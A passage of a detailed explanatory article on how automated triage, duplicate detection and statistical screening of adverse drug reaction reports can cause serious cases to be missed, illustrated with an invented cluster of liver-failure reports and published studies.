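Lieber and colleagues studied a different decision at Lareb, the Dutch pharmacovigilance centre, where trained assessors sort reports by hand into those that need in-depth clinical review and those that can go straight into the database. Clinical review of individual reports still produces most of Lareb's signals, so a report that goes straight into the database misses the step most likely to get it noticed, although it is still included in the statistics.

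The researchers used 49,928 reports from 2019 to 2022. Assessors had marked 36.5% of them for review. The researchers trained a set of decision trees on 70% of the reports and tested it on the rest. The AUROC was 0.92, up from 0.75 for an earlier model. They also report a recall of 86.4%, a precision of 89.3% and an accuracy of 84.8%.

Those last three figures fit together almost exactly if recall and precision describe the reports that could skip review. They don't fit if recall means the share of reports needing a clinician's review that the model found, because with 36.5% of reports in that class, the accuracy would be about 91%. The first reading is an inference from the published totals. If it is right, the model found about 82% of the reports that needed a clinician's review and missed about 1,000 out of 5,600.

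The test may also overstate how well the model would do on the day a report arrives. One of the model's most useful clues was the length of the free text. But staff add follow-up information to the same field, and they request it more often for cases that interest them. So some texts were long because an assessor had already picked out the case.

Drug companies have also built seriousness classifiers. *Application of Augmented Intelligence for Pharmacovigilance Case Seriousness Determination* (Routray, Tetarenko and colleagues, 2019) describes one with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.79, according to Ball and Dal Pan. An F1 of 0.78 is hard to interpret for triage because it could mean 90% recall and 69% precision, or the reverse, in which case the classifier would miss almost a third of the serious reports.

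Most of this evidence comes from tests, but Bergman and colleagues mention a deployed system in which French health authorities use simpler models to identify adverse reactions in reports and classify their seriousness.

The FDA's InfoViP affects a different decision. It sorts reports by the quality of their information, and those with enough information go on to causality assessment, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The FDA describes a two-step approach that first identifies the reports with the poorest information, then looks among the rest for those most likely to show a strong link between drug and event. Ball and Dal Pan report F1 scores above 0.80 for the best algorithms at the first step.

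This is a sensible way to save time when a reviewer has hundreds of reports of the same event. It is riskier for a rare event, because a report with little information can still be important. A two-line report of fatal liver failure may be useless for judging causality but still justify calling the hospital for more information.

### A new reaction behind a good average

A classifier can have an overall sensitivity of 98% and still miss every report of one particular reaction. Suppose 80 of the 5,000 urgent reports describe a reaction that nobody has seen before, and the classifier misses all 80. If it misses only 20 of the other 4,920, its overall sensitivity is still 98%. Missing all eight liver-failure reports in the invented case would lower overall sensitivity by 0.16 percentage points.

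In the invented case, the classifier misses two of the eight urgent reports. If each urgent report had an independent 2% chance of being missed, two or more misses among eight would happen about 1% of the time. That's a reason to suspect the classifier has a particular problem with these reports, though an agency monitoring a thousand drugs would expect a few such clusters by chance.

Classifiers are prone to mishandling reports of new reactions because they learn from past reports, which contain no examples of those reactions. *Artificial intelligence and computational methods in the Asia-Pacific pharmacovigilance landscape* (2026), a systematic review, lists technical problems that studies report, including poor detection of rare reactions and training data in which one class greatly outnumbers another.

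Liver failure is a familiar illness, so a model that reads only the text should usually recognise it as serious even with a new drug. The danger is greater for a syndrome that doctors don't yet have a name for, or for a model that uses information about the drug. The Lareb model does the latter, and the drug's name was one of its most important clues. Its developers converted categories such as drug names into numbers with a formula called weight of evidence:

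WOE = ln(share of review-worthy reports that have this value ÷ share of other reports that have it)

If a drug appears in 2% of the review-worthy reports and 1% of the others, its value is ln 2, or about 0.69. A drug with no past reports has no such ratio. The new drug in the invented case has 400 reports, but nearly all of them describe nausea, headaches and rashes. If assessors sent most of those straight to the database and the developers then retrained the model, the drug's value would probably be negative, which would lower the scores of its few serious reports.

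The published tests also leave out Covid-19 vaccine reports, the period's most demanding case. Lieber and colleagues excluded all vaccine reports because assessors had used different criteria for them. Bergman and colleagues excluded Covid-19 vaccine reports, which had risen rapidly and had an unusual mix of serious and non-serious events. Both decisions make sense for building a model, but a triage system would have to cope with a surge of reports about new products given to millions of people.

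Models that judge causality may be even less able to recognise something new. CIOMS describes a company's model for "solicited" reports, which companies collect through organised programmes rather than receive unprompted. Drug-safety physicians helped to build a decision tree, and developers used its structure for a Bayesian network, a model that combines the probabilities of linked factors. The developers trained the network on 50,000 cases and tested it on another 20,000. Its sensitivity was 90%. Of the cases it classed as drug-related, medical experts had classed 77.8% the same way.

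The factors in the model include whether the drug's label lists the event, whether the event returned when the patient took the drug again, and how disproportionately often the drug and the event appear together in the database. A newly discovered reaction is not yet on the label and its statistical association with the drug is still weak, so these two factors count against the drug being the cause. A good match in timing or a positive rechallenge could outweigh them, but many reports contain neither.

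The test doesn't show how often this happens. The developers had too little expert-labelled data from other sources, which limited what they could learn about drug–event pairs outside the company's own data. CIOMS adds that the published work has no plan for human oversight in routine use and gives no basis for judging fairness. The company's team considered solicited cases a lower-risk place to start, and nothing in the results supports extending the model to spontaneous reports.

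Ball and Dal Pan suggest running a separate program alongside a classifier that uses fixed rules to look for events such as drug-induced liver injury and anaphylaxis. Such a rule would probably catch the terse hospital note, which contains the words "liver failure", but it could easily miss the daughter's email. They also suggest using a classifier only where there are many reports of the same drug and event, so that a few mistakes can't change the conclusion. People would then still review the eight liver-failure reports, provided the reports were coded well enough for someone to know there were eight.

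### Wrong label, wrong desk

A wrong "not serious" label usually delays a report, but a wrong "not valid" label can suppress it altogether. Suppose the daughter's email had gone to the company's general inbox and the software hadn't recognised "liver has given up" as an adverse event. The email would have failed the validity check, and nobody would have followed it up unless someone realised it was meant as a report of harm.

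Finding the event in the text can be much harder than extracting other fields. In an early company trial that Ball and Dal Pan cite, F1 scores reached 0.91 for the reporter's occupation, but the lowest score, 0.36, was for finding the sentences that describe the event. Today's language models should do better with everyday wording, but a company needs to test this on its own mail, including mail it has classed as irrelevant.

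The label "product complaint" can misroute a report that also describes a possible side effect. A patient might write that the tablets in her latest box were crumbling when she opened it, and that her eyes have turned yellow since she started taking them. Both a quality team and a safety team need to see this message, but a classifier that has to choose one label will send it to only one of them. Allowing several labels per message and sending a copy to each team would fix this, though it would duplicate some work.

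A misrouted report may then pass through a second classifier built for another purpose. HHS's *AI Tool for Risk-based FAR Review & Decision Support* describes a model the FDA already uses to sort Field Alert Reports into low, medium and high risk. Companies file these reports about quality problems in drugs they have distributed. A human reviewer makes the decision, but a tool designed to rank manufacturing problems is poorly suited to catching a liver injury mentioned in passing.

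Routing becomes a larger question with AEMS, because the FDA plans to use it for complaints and whistleblower submissions as well as adverse events. There's a good argument for combining them, since patients don't know how the agency divides its work, and staff can move a misdirected message without sending it to another system. The FDA also expects to find trends across product types more easily.

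But the platform then needs a reliable way to separate these documents, and some belong in more than one place. Suppose a company employee writes to the FDA that managers have been marking cases of liver failure as non-serious. The letter fails the validity check for a safety report because it names no patient. Since it alleges misconduct, it goes to investigators, who may restrict access to protect the employee. The drug-safety reviewers, who could use the information immediately, might not hear of it until the investigation ends.

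The opposite mistake, treating the letter as an ordinary adverse event report, could harm the employee who sent it. Identifying details could reach staff who shouldn't see them, or the public dashboard if the redaction failed. Both cases are hypothetical. The FDA mentions AI for redaction and digitisation but not for sorting submissions between these streams, and people may do the sorting.

### Irrelevant details about the patient

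Triage should give the same answer for two patients with the same medical facts. Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025), in *Robust or Suggestible?*, tested whether social details change language models' answers about drug safety. They took 1,000 FAERS reports about cancer patients, gave GPT-4o and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B each patient's age, sex, weight, disease and drug, and asked them whether a particular adverse event would happen. They then added one of 25 social descriptions, such as "a homeowner", and asked the model to answer as a general practitioner, a specialist or a patient.

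The table gives the share of "yes" answers when the models answered as general practitioners.

| Descriptions compared | GPT-4o | Bio-Medical-Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless / homeowner | 76.3% / 51.8% | 73.0% / 50.1% |
| Uninsured / privately insured | 58.1% / 49.6% | 66.9% / 49.1% |
| No high-school diploma / postgraduate degree | 59.8% / 54.8% | 73.7% / 45.9% |
| Arabic-speaking / English-speaking | 68.6% / 67.0% | 60.6% / 40.8% |

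Some of the explanations were wrong. One attributed hair loss from chemotherapy to the patient being a high-school graduate, and another suggested that a retired patient would have less abdominal discomfort because of lower work stress. When Liu and colleagues removed the answers that mentioned the social detail, differences between the groups remained.

Liu and colleagues call the share of "yes" answers accuracy, because every event in the data had been reported. But the data included no cases where the right answer was "no", so a model that always said "yes" would score 100%. The prompt also gave "yes" as the answer without the social detail and told the model to re-evaluate with that detail, which could itself have led the model to change its answer. The task was also to predict an event, whereas triage deals with an event that somebody has already reported.

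The study shows that irrelevant details can change these models' answers when a prompt draws attention to those details, but it gives little idea of how often this would happen in triage. It is also uncertain which patients any harm would affect. In this test, homeowners and people with private insurance received fewer "yes" answers. But a model that associates homelessness with overdoses might also attribute a homeless patient's liver failure to the patient's circumstances instead of the drug, and so give a lower causality score.

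*Rethinking Drug Safety Signal Detection and Causality Assessment* (Chhikara and Hammad, 2025) summarises a much larger experiment by Omar and colleagues, in which nine models produced over 1.7 million outputs on standardised emergency cases. The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, mental health referrals or invasive treatment when the patient was described as Black or homeless, even though the medical facts were the same. This experiment is closer to triage, but it concerns the treatment of patients, not the handling of reports.

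The wording of the task may affect triage decisions. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional stories did not change language models' decisions in institutional tasks with explicit rules about which information counts. It also cites work in which the supposed source of a statement, or its moral framing, did change models' behaviour. For triage, these findings favour asking whether the report mentions a hospital stay, which is part of the definition of a serious event, rather than how worrying the case seems. The system still needs to be tested on safety reports.

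### Patients missing from the data

A model can also do badly for a group of patients because its training data contain few of them. Chhikara and Hammad argue that people with poor access to health care, or little trust in it, are less likely to appear in medical records and safety reports. Some reactions are much more common in particular populations. The gene variant HLA-B*1502, for instance, is linked to severe skin reactions that are significantly more common in East Asian patients. A model trained mostly on other patients may have seen few examples of such a reaction. (The country a report comes from can cause problems of its own, especially in duplicate detection.)

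Good average results can also hide this. Suppose one group accounts for 200 of the 5,000 urgent reports in the earlier example, and the classifier finds only 70% of them, missing 60. If it misses only 40 of the other 4,800, it still finds 98% of urgent reports overall. Chhikara and Hammad warn of this pattern, but their article is an opinion piece and contains no measurements from a drug-safety triage system.

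An agency could look for the problem by calculating sensitivity separately for each group, but many reports leave out basic details about the patient, and privacy rules can limit access to others, such as race. Filling in missing details can also introduce errors. Lieber and colleagues replaced a missing age, weight or height with an estimate from the two most similar reports. This works well enough for a typical patient, but a child whose age is missing may enter the model as an adult if the most similar reports describe adults.

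## Deciding which reports describe the same case: duplicate detection

Even after correct coding and triage, a report can drop out of the count because software matches it to a patient already in the database. In the invented case, one of the eight reports of liver failure is lost this way.

### Why the same case arrives more than once

A hospital doctor might report a case to the regulator and also to the drug's manufacturer, which then has to report it too. A follow-up letter may get a new case number when it should have been added to the first report. If the patient took three suspect drugs from three companies, each company may file its own report. If the doctor publishes the case in a journal, every company that sells one of the drugs may find the article and report the case again.

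Estimates of how many reports are duplicates vary widely. Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues (2024) reviewed 58 publications in *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*. Among VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010 with enough information to check, 2.5% were duplicates, compared with 11% of reports from the medical literature. The rate was 0.7% for Spain and 15% for Austria and the Czech Republic. In the US database, 28 of 141 reports of a dangerous drop in blood platelets after quinine were duplicates.

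In *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, FDA staff (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,297 reports from 12 safety reviews that the agency finished in 2020. Two reviewers read each report, and a third person settled disagreements. They classed 901 reports (39%) as duplicates. These formed 237 sets, the largest with 21 reports of one case. The share of duplicates ranged from none in one review to 94% in another.

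The duplicates were more likely than the other reports to be serious (97% against 83%) and to come from abroad (82% against 37%). In 42% of the duplicates, the text mentioned another regulator's database. Since 2018, the European Medicines Agency has required some companies to monitor its database. A company that finds another firm's report there may have to send it to the FDA, which may already have it.

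Because duplicates are common among serious cases, a regulator can't leave them in. Eight reports of liver failure might describe three patients, and a safety team could spend weeks on a false alarm. Duplicates can also hide a signal, because extra copies of reports linking the same event to other drugs raise the background rate used to calculate the new drug's PRR.

A false merge lowers the new drug's count and is harder to notice than a missed duplicate. When software misses a duplicate, both records stay in view, and a reader may notice that they describe the same case. A false merge combines two patients into one record, so the list shows one fewer case.

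### Why a simple rule is not enough

Looking only for reports that agree on every important field would miss most duplicates. Janiczak and colleagues compared seven fields within each of their 237 sets, and only 39 sets (16%) agreed on all seven. Sex agreed in 94% of sets and age in 89%, after the researchers filled some gaps by reading the narratives. The coded adverse events agreed in only 29%, because two coders can reasonably choose different terms for the same illness.

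A looser rule catches more duplicates but also more reports of different patients who resemble each other. Panajotovikj and Mestres used matching that removed 6 million reports from FAERS. It allows one missing entry or a one-character difference in certain fields, and it counts a field as matching if it is blank in both reports. Many FAERS reports lack the patient's age or sex, so two sparse reports of the same event with the same drug can count as an exact match even though they contain almost nothing about the patient.

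### How record linkage scores a pair

Probabilistic record linkage replaces the rule with a score. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has used one such method, vigiMatch, in VigiBase for more than a decade. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes how vigiMatch works and tests a new version, vigiMatch2025, against the older vigiMatch2017. All four researchers worked at the centre when they did the study.

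The first step is blocking, which rules out most pairs without scoring them. The 27 million drug reports in the study form about 360 trillion possible pairs. Both versions of vigiMatch consider only pairs of reports that share an active substance and each list an adverse event from the same top-level branch of MedDRA.

An earlier coding error can cause duplicate detection to miss a match. The Portuguese report in the invented case has only the code for a raised liver enzyme. If the patient's daughter also reported the case and a coder entered liver failure, the two codes would be in different branches. The software would not compare the reports, and the patient would count twice, once under each event.

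Each remaining pair gets a score for every field. The score is a log-likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations for the values in the two reports:

score = ln(probability of these values if the reports describe the same case ÷ probability if they describe unrelated cases)

A positive score favours a duplicate and a negative score favours two separate cases. To calculate the probabilities, vigiMatch uses a "hit-miss model". A recorded value is a hit if it is the true one and a miss if it has nothing to do with the truth, for instance because of a typing error. Let p be the share of all reports that have a given value, and c the chance that at least one of the two records is a miss. Ignoring blank fields, the scores are:

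- same value in both reports: ln((1 − c)/p + c)
- different values: ln c

The first formula is a ratio of two probabilities. Two reports of the same case can agree on a value because both are hits, with probability (1 − c)p, or by coincidence when at least one is a miss, with probability cp². The formula divides the sum of these by p², the probability that two unrelated reports agree on that value.

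The rarer a shared value is, the more points it adds. With c at 0.05, two reports that share a common painkiller mentioned in one report in 50 get 3.9 points, while two that share a drug mentioned in only one report in 67,500 get 11.1. The penalty for a mismatch depends only on how often that field is wrong, not on the value. Sex is usually recorded correctly, so a mismatch subtracts 3.9 points if c is 0.02. Event coding is less reliable, and a mismatch subtracts only 1.2 points if c is 0.30. A field that is blank in either report adds nothing, whereas the simpler matching of FAERS can give two reports points for a field that both leave blank.

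The older version of vigiMatch adds up the field scores and flags the pair as a suspected duplicate if the total exceeds a threshold. Adding the scores is valid only if the fields are independent. But drugs that doctors prescribe together, or a drug and its well-known side effect, appear together more often than they would by chance, so the method subtracts points for such combinations.

The threshold has to be high because duplicates are rare among all possible pairs. In one test by Barrett and colleagues, the new version found 54 true duplicates among 20.5 billion random pairs of drug reports, or one in about 380 million. If that were the true rate, a pair would need a score of about 20 (the natural logarithm of 380 million) to have an even chance of being a duplicate.

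The developers of the older version first calculated its threshold from the spread of scores, but the threshold kept rising as the database grew, so they set it to the average score of known duplicates instead. This is practical, but roughly half of known duplicates will score below the threshold.

### What the new version changed

The older version used worldwide frequencies for drugs and events. A malaria drug might appear in a tiny share of all VigiBase reports but a large share of those from one country, where two reports could easily list it without describing the same case. The new version uses frequencies from the reports' country of origin, and worldwide ones only when the two reports come from different countries.

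The older version also gave points when two reports shared a reporting country, and more points if that country had few reports. This in effect lowered the threshold for those countries, although there is no reason to think they produce more duplicates. The new version does not use reporting country.

The older version compared only the date the reaction began. The new one also collects the start and end dates of reactions and treatments, including dates that appear only in the narrative. It represents each report as a list of every day from 1900 to 2050, marks the days that appear in the report, and spreads each mark over a seven-day window so that nearby dates count as partial matches. It ignores 1 January, because some organisations used to enter that date when they didn't know the day or month.

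The new version also learns how to weight each kind of evidence. Staff at the centre labelled 1,817 pairs, and the developers used 60% of them, together with millions of random pairs that were almost certainly not duplicates, to train two support vector machines. A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. Here, each one computes a weighted sum of the evidence and compares it with a threshold. One is for drugs and the other is for vaccines, where a single campaign can produce thousands of reports about people of the same age who had the same injection in the same week. The vaccine model gives less weight to matching age and sex, and penalises a mismatch on sex more heavily.

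Finally, the new version rejects any pair whose age, sex and dates together count against a match, however well the drugs and events agree. This protects against false merges but lets an error in one field block a correct match. *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*, the preprint of the same study, gives the example of two detailed reports of the same man's illness. Both narratives gave his age as 48, but one report had 42 or 43 in the age field. That was enough to reject the pair, although its total score was otherwise well above the threshold.

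### How often it is right

Barrett and colleagues measured precision by running each model on random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100, then having a doctor judge whether those were true duplicates. They measured recall on duplicates from regulators in the United States, Britain and Spain and from the Dutch centre Lareb, along with some of their own labelled pairs.

| Method | Precision | Recall across test sets |
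|---|---|---|
| Older version, drugs | 41% | 24–53% |
| New version, drugs | 54% | 40–86% |
| New version, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

There is no vaccine figure for the older version because the centre had stopped using it on vaccine reports after too many false matches. The study also leaves out Covid-19 vaccine reports, as the published tests of triage models do.

For drugs, the evidence for better recall is stronger than the evidence for better precision. The new version found more of the known duplicates than the old one in every test set. Many of the duplicates from Britain, Spain and the Netherlands were easy to find because one report included the other's case number, which the new version looks for. But it still did better than the old version when the researchers turned that feature off. With only 100 flagged pairs per model, the difference between 41% and 54% precision could be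 due to chance.

A precision of 54% means that the doctor judged 46 of the 100 flagged pairs of drug reports not to be duplicates. In one such pair, from a large country in the Americas, the two reports shared three drugs, two reactions and the patient's sex, but neither gave an age or a date. They may well have described the same man, but there was too little evidence to conclude that they did.

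The doctor's judgement is uncertain. The instructions told the annotators to decide as if placing a bet, because in most cases only the national centre that sent the reports could confirm whether they were duplicates. A second annotator labelled the same pairs, and the two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

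Barrett and colleagues point out that many of the wrongly flagged pairs were related in some other way, which makes the errors understandable. The reports could come from the same doctor or clinical study, or describe members of one family. But merging them does the same damage as merging unrelated reports. If a doctor reports two patients with liver failure on the same new drug, merging the reports counts them as one patient.

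### Losing a country's reports

The study's most striking results come from tests within single countries. The researchers chose two African countries where they had already seen many false matches, and one European country for comparison. They ran both versions on every possible pair of reports within each country and calculated how many reports would remain if they kept one from each group of suspected duplicates. The doctor checked 15 flagged pairs per country and version.

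| | African country A | African country B | European country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in VigiBase | 19,042 | 4,363 | 1,004 |
| Older version would remove | 5,679 (30%) | 860 (20%) | 28 (3%) |
| New version would remove | 286 (1.5%) | 120 (3%) | 17 (2%) |
| True duplicates in sample, older version | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| True duplicates in sample, new version | 6 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

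In country A, the older version would have removed almost a third of all reports, and the doctor found no true duplicates in a sample of 15 flagged pairs. That result from such a small sample is compatible with a true precision of up to about 18%, and a sample of flagged pairs doesn't translate directly into a share of removed reports. But even at 18%, most of the flagged pairs would describe different patients.

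The new version is much better here but still unreliable. If its result of 6 out of 15 held for all 286 removals in country A, about 170 of the removed reports would still describe separate patients. In the European country, it was no more precise than the older version.

These numbers come from an evaluation, and the researchers don't report that anyone deleted the 5,679 reports. The older version was in routine use on drug reports, so an analyst who filtered out its suspected duplicates could have lost many of these patients' reports, but nobody has published how often that happened. The two countries with a known problem also don't represent all of Africa, and Kiguba and colleagues found hardly any information about duplication in African databases.

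In one example from the preprint, the older version wrongly matched reports of two patients in a populous African country. One patient was male and the other female, and their weights were very different, but they had the same reaction within a day of each other after taking the same three drugs. The drugs and the reaction are uncommon worldwide, so the older version counted the agreement as strong evidence of a duplicate. In that country, however, about one report in six mentions the reaction, and one in four mentions at least one of the drugs.

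The new version gives the shared drugs and reactions in this pair 0.36 points. It gave 2.78 points to the pair from the Americas, which also shared three drugs and two reactions. (These scores are on the new version's own scale, where the threshold is much lower than 20.)

These errors most affect countries that submit few reports. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that only 1.6% of VigiBase reports, excluding those about Covid-19 vaccines, come from the WHO's African Region. Mass treatment programmes, such as those against malaria or parasitic worms, make the problem worse because thousands of people take the same drugs on the same days, which makes their reports look alike. This would also be true of reports about a new injury caused by one of those drugs.

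### The FDA's algorithm

The FDA has more information than the Uppsala centre, because it holds full narratives while many countries send VigiBase only stripped-down records. CIOMS describes a deduplication system at an unnamed regulator with more than 28 million reports on drugs and biologics. The regulator is almost certainly the FDA, because the description matches the FDA's entry in the HHS inventory and CIOMS illustrates the accompanying review tool with a picture of the FDA's InfoViP.

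A first pass discards pairs of reports that differ too much in patient details and other features. An algorithm then extracts clinical details from the narratives, combines them with the structured fields and gives each remaining pair two similarity scores. The system joins pairs above a threshold into networks and splits the networks into tightly linked groups. Without that split, the system could group reports about different people because report A resembles B and B resembles C, even though A and C may have little in common. The system then picks the most representative report in each group as the reference case, flags the others as duplicates and excludes them from statistical screening.

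By 30 July 2025, the system had screened more than 30 million past reports and was processing about 8,000 new ones a day. These figures are firmer evidence of use than the HHS inventory. CIOMS is not quite consistent about what happens to the results. One passage describes the exclusion from screening as part of the system, while another mentions a plan to bring the results into the screening calculations.

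The published accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. In an early study, the algorithm found 77% of known duplicate pairs in a set of vaccine reports but only 13% in a set of reports on biologics, with precision of 95% and 100% respectively. A system that finds 13% of duplicates at perfect precision rarely merges reports about different patients, but it misses most duplicates. The developers later refined the algorithm and achieved an F1 score above 0.9 "in some cases", but this doesn't show how it performed in the others or how much precision they gave up to find more duplicates.

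The final validation used about 2,300 reports that FDA reviewers had labelled. These appear to be the same reports that Janiczak and colleagues analysed, and Barrett and colleagues used some of them too. Three publications therefore rely partly on one collection, which came from 12 reviews that the FDA did not choose at random. Results from this collection can't show whether VigiMatch or the FDA's system is better, because Barrett and colleagues had only the limited VigiBase versions of the reports.

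CIOMS acknowledges that people cannot check the output for the whole database, that the agency has no solid quality-assurance plan yet, and that nobody has investigated how merging reports affects signal detection. HHS nevertheless lists the algorithm as a support for statistical screening.

People check the results when they review a series of cases, because the review tool shows them each group and lets them change the reference case. CIOMS concludes that this eliminates any risk for such reviews, which is too strong even if reviewers check every group carefully. A review often begins because statistical screening has picked out a drug and an event, and if false merges have already lowered the count for that pair, the review may never start.

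### The second loss: two women become one

Suppose two of the eight patients with liver failure are 58-year-old women living in the same country. One started the new drug on 2 March and fell ill on 11 April. The other started on 5 March and fell ill on 13 April. They were treated in hospitals 300 kilometres apart, but the records contain no hospital names. The first woman had a transplant and survived, and the second died.

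The simplified formulas show how a linkage method would treat them. The frequencies and error rates below are invented, except for the drug's frequency, which corresponds to 400 reports in a database of 27 million.

| What the reports share | Share of all reports (p) | Chance of a miss (c) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug | 1 in 67,500 | 0.05 | 11.1 |
| Liver failure | 1 in 1,000 | 0.30 | 6.6 |
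| Age 58 | 1 in 50 | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| Female sex | 3 in 5 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Dates a few days apart | – | – | 2.0 (assumed) |

The total is about 24, well above the break-even score of about 20. Liver failure makes up 2% of this drug's reports, 20 times its share of the whole database, so correcting for drugs and events that occur together would subtract ln 20, or about 3 points, leaving about 21. At this score the odds are roughly three to one that the reports describe the same woman, so the software merges them. If a method merged every pair at those odds, about a quarter of the merges would combine reports about different patients, even if all its probabilities were correct.

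The two women's different outcomes don't help vigiMatch tell their reports apart, because the new version ignores outcome. Outcome proved a weak guide, since a follow-up report on the same patient often gives a new one. The second woman's death could therefore be mistaken for a later update on the first woman.

After the correction, any two of the eight reports get about 15 of the 20 points just for sharing the drug and the event. A few coincidences in the patients' age, sex and dates supply the rest. But a new signal also appears as a group of reports that share an unusual drug and an unusual event.

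The risk is greatest when the drug is new. If one report in 100 mentioned the drug, a match on it would add 4.6 points instead of 11.1, and the two women's reports would remain separate. Country-specific frequencies don't help, because a new drug is rare in every country's reports. As reports of the drug accumulate, a match adds fewer points, but by then the early cases may already be missing from the count.

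Comparing narratives can help find duplicates, since doctors may describe different patients in different words, but it produces more false matches when reports concern the same drug and the same kind of harm. Janiczak and colleagues used a language model to score how similar two narratives are. When they paired non-duplicate reports at random from all 12 reviews, a threshold that caught 96% of duplicates also caught 6% of non-duplicate pairs. They then compared reports only within the same review, so that most concerned the same drug and the same kind of harm. The threshold they chose for this comparison caught 92% of duplicates and 30% of non-duplicate pairs.

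Eight different patients form 28 pairs. At a false-match rate of 30%, about eight of those pairs would look like duplicates, compared with one or two at 6%. The letters in the invented case are worded differently, so their rate might be lower. But if a company uses one language model to write all its English narratives, the narratives could become more alike than the letters they came from. Splitting networks into tightly linked groups gives little protection here, because patients who all resemble one another form a tight group.

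Regulators still have reason to merge reports within clusters. Some clusters are one patient reported many times, as the set of 21 shows, and others could be copies filed deliberately. But a pair from a small cluster around a new drug deserves human review more than a pair of nausea reports for an old drug, because one wrong merge removes a much larger share of the evidence. Barrett and colleagues suggest using a second, slower model, possibly a large language model, to separate true duplicates from reports that are merely related, but they haven't tested one.

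### Linking reports or deleting them

The harm from a false merge depends on what the database operator does with the second report. If the operator deletes it, the information is gone unless the sender still has a copy. If the operator keeps both reports and links them, a reviewer can break the link and restore the missing patient. According to CIOMS, the FDA's system leaves the extra reports out of the calculations but flags them, so a reviewer can still find them.

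Links also let an organisation benefit from better software. Suppose African country A had linked its reports using the older version of vigiMatch and then switched to the new one. It could discard the old links, run the new version, and count 5,393 more reports. If it had deleted the suspected duplicates, it would have no reports to restore. For this to work, the database has to record each link's score, date and the software version that made it.

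Keeping both reports is useful even when the match is correct. In the FDA sample, 222 sets of duplicates described serious cases, and in 94 of those sets the reports listed different serious outcomes. For example, one report might list a hospital stay and another both a hospital stay and a threat to life. Janiczak and colleagues say that one report sometimes contains critical information that another lacks. They ask whether analysts should keep the first report, the best one or a new record that combines them all, and know of no published research that compares these choices.

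A unique case number that stayed with each report would avoid much of this guesswork, and Kiguba and colleagues recommend using one consistently worldwide. At present, case numbers are too rare and too unreliable to serve this purpose. Barrett and colleagues could link only about 65,000 pairs in VigiBase through quoted case numbers, and only 76% of such links were correct in a preliminary check.

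With reversible links, counts change whenever the software does, so analysts have to record which version they used. Making links reversible also doesn't correct the wrong ones. As long as the two women's reports are linked, the statistics include one case of liver failure where there should be two, just as if someone had deleted the second report. To break the link, a reviewer has to open both records and notice that one woman had a transplant and the other died.

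## Finding a signal in the counts: statistical screening and automated dismissal

A search for liver failure under the new drug returns four reports instead of eight. Staff who monitor hundreds of drugs can't read every report, so they rely on statistical screening to flag the drug-event pairs that stand out. If the screening flags liver failure, somebody will probably open the four reports and may look for more.

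### From counts to a ratio

The calculation sorts every report in the database into one of four cells. With all eight cases in place, and an invented background of one million reports on other drugs, the table looks like this:

| | Liver failure | No liver failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 8 | b = 392 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 5,000 | d = 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the new drug's reports by its share of all the others:

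PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4.0

Eight is a small number, and chance could easily have made it five or twelve. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty:

PRR × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)))

Here the square root is 0.35 and the interval runs from 2.0 to 7.9. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the term 1/a, so a few more cases would narrow the interval, while a larger database would barely change it.

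An organisation then needs a rule for what counts as a flag. Panajotovikj and Mestres required at least five reports and a lower bound above 1. The new drug meets both criteria, with eight reports and a lower bound of 2.0.

### What the other measures do with small counts

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. *Early postmarketing reporting patterns of resmetirom in FAERS*, a study of a newly approved drug, gives the formula as ad ÷ bc and adds 0.5 to every cell if one of the four is zero, because the ROR would otherwise be zero or impossible to calculate. For the new drug, the ROR is 4.1, with an interval from 2.0 to 8.2. The ROR and PRR are always close when the event makes up a small share of the reports.

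Both ratios are unreliable when counts are very small. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* warns that they become unstable and produce many false positives for very rare events. Suppose a drug has ten reports, and one of them describes an event that appears in one in 1,000 reports on other drugs. That single report produces a PRR of 100 with a lower bound of about 16.

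The information component (IC) deals with this by comparing the observed count with the count one would expect if the drug and the event were unrelated. *Incretin-Based Drugs for Obesity*, which applies it to European reports on weight-loss drugs, uses this version:

IC = log₂[(a + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5)]

E, the expected count, is the drug's total reports times the event's total reports, divided by all reports in the database. An IC of 0 means the event was reported with the drug as often as expected, and each additional point means a doubling relative to the expected count. The usual rule flags a drug-event pair if the lower end of the IC's 95% interval is above 0.

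Adding 0.5 to both counts is a simple form of Bayesian shrinkage. It builds in a weak assumption that the drug and event are unrelated, which enough reports can outweigh. For the drug with ten reports, the expected count is 0.01, so the ratio inside the brackets is 1.5 ÷ 0.51, or about 3 instead of 100. The lower bound is far below 0, so the rule does not flag the pair. With 5,000 observed reports, adding 0.5 would make no visible difference.

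A minimum of five reports also removes that false alarm, but more crudely. If a drug has three reports of an event and the expected count is 0.1, the IC is about 2.5, with a lower bound of about 0.5. The IC rule would flag the pair, but the five-report rule would not flag it until two more cases were reported. When the drug is new and the event is rare and often fatal, that delay is a reason to prefer shrinkage to a fixed minimum.

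For the eight liver-failure reports, the expected count is 2.0, the IC is 1.8 and its lower bound is about 0.6. All three measures therefore flag the full set of reports.

### What a flag means

A flag means that people reported an event unusually often with a drug. The drug may cause the event, but the disease being treated may also cause it, a news story may have prompted reports, or patients may often take the drug with another drug that causes it. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, warn that users often misunderstand the goal of these methods and draw wrong conclusions because they ignore assumptions that the data violate.

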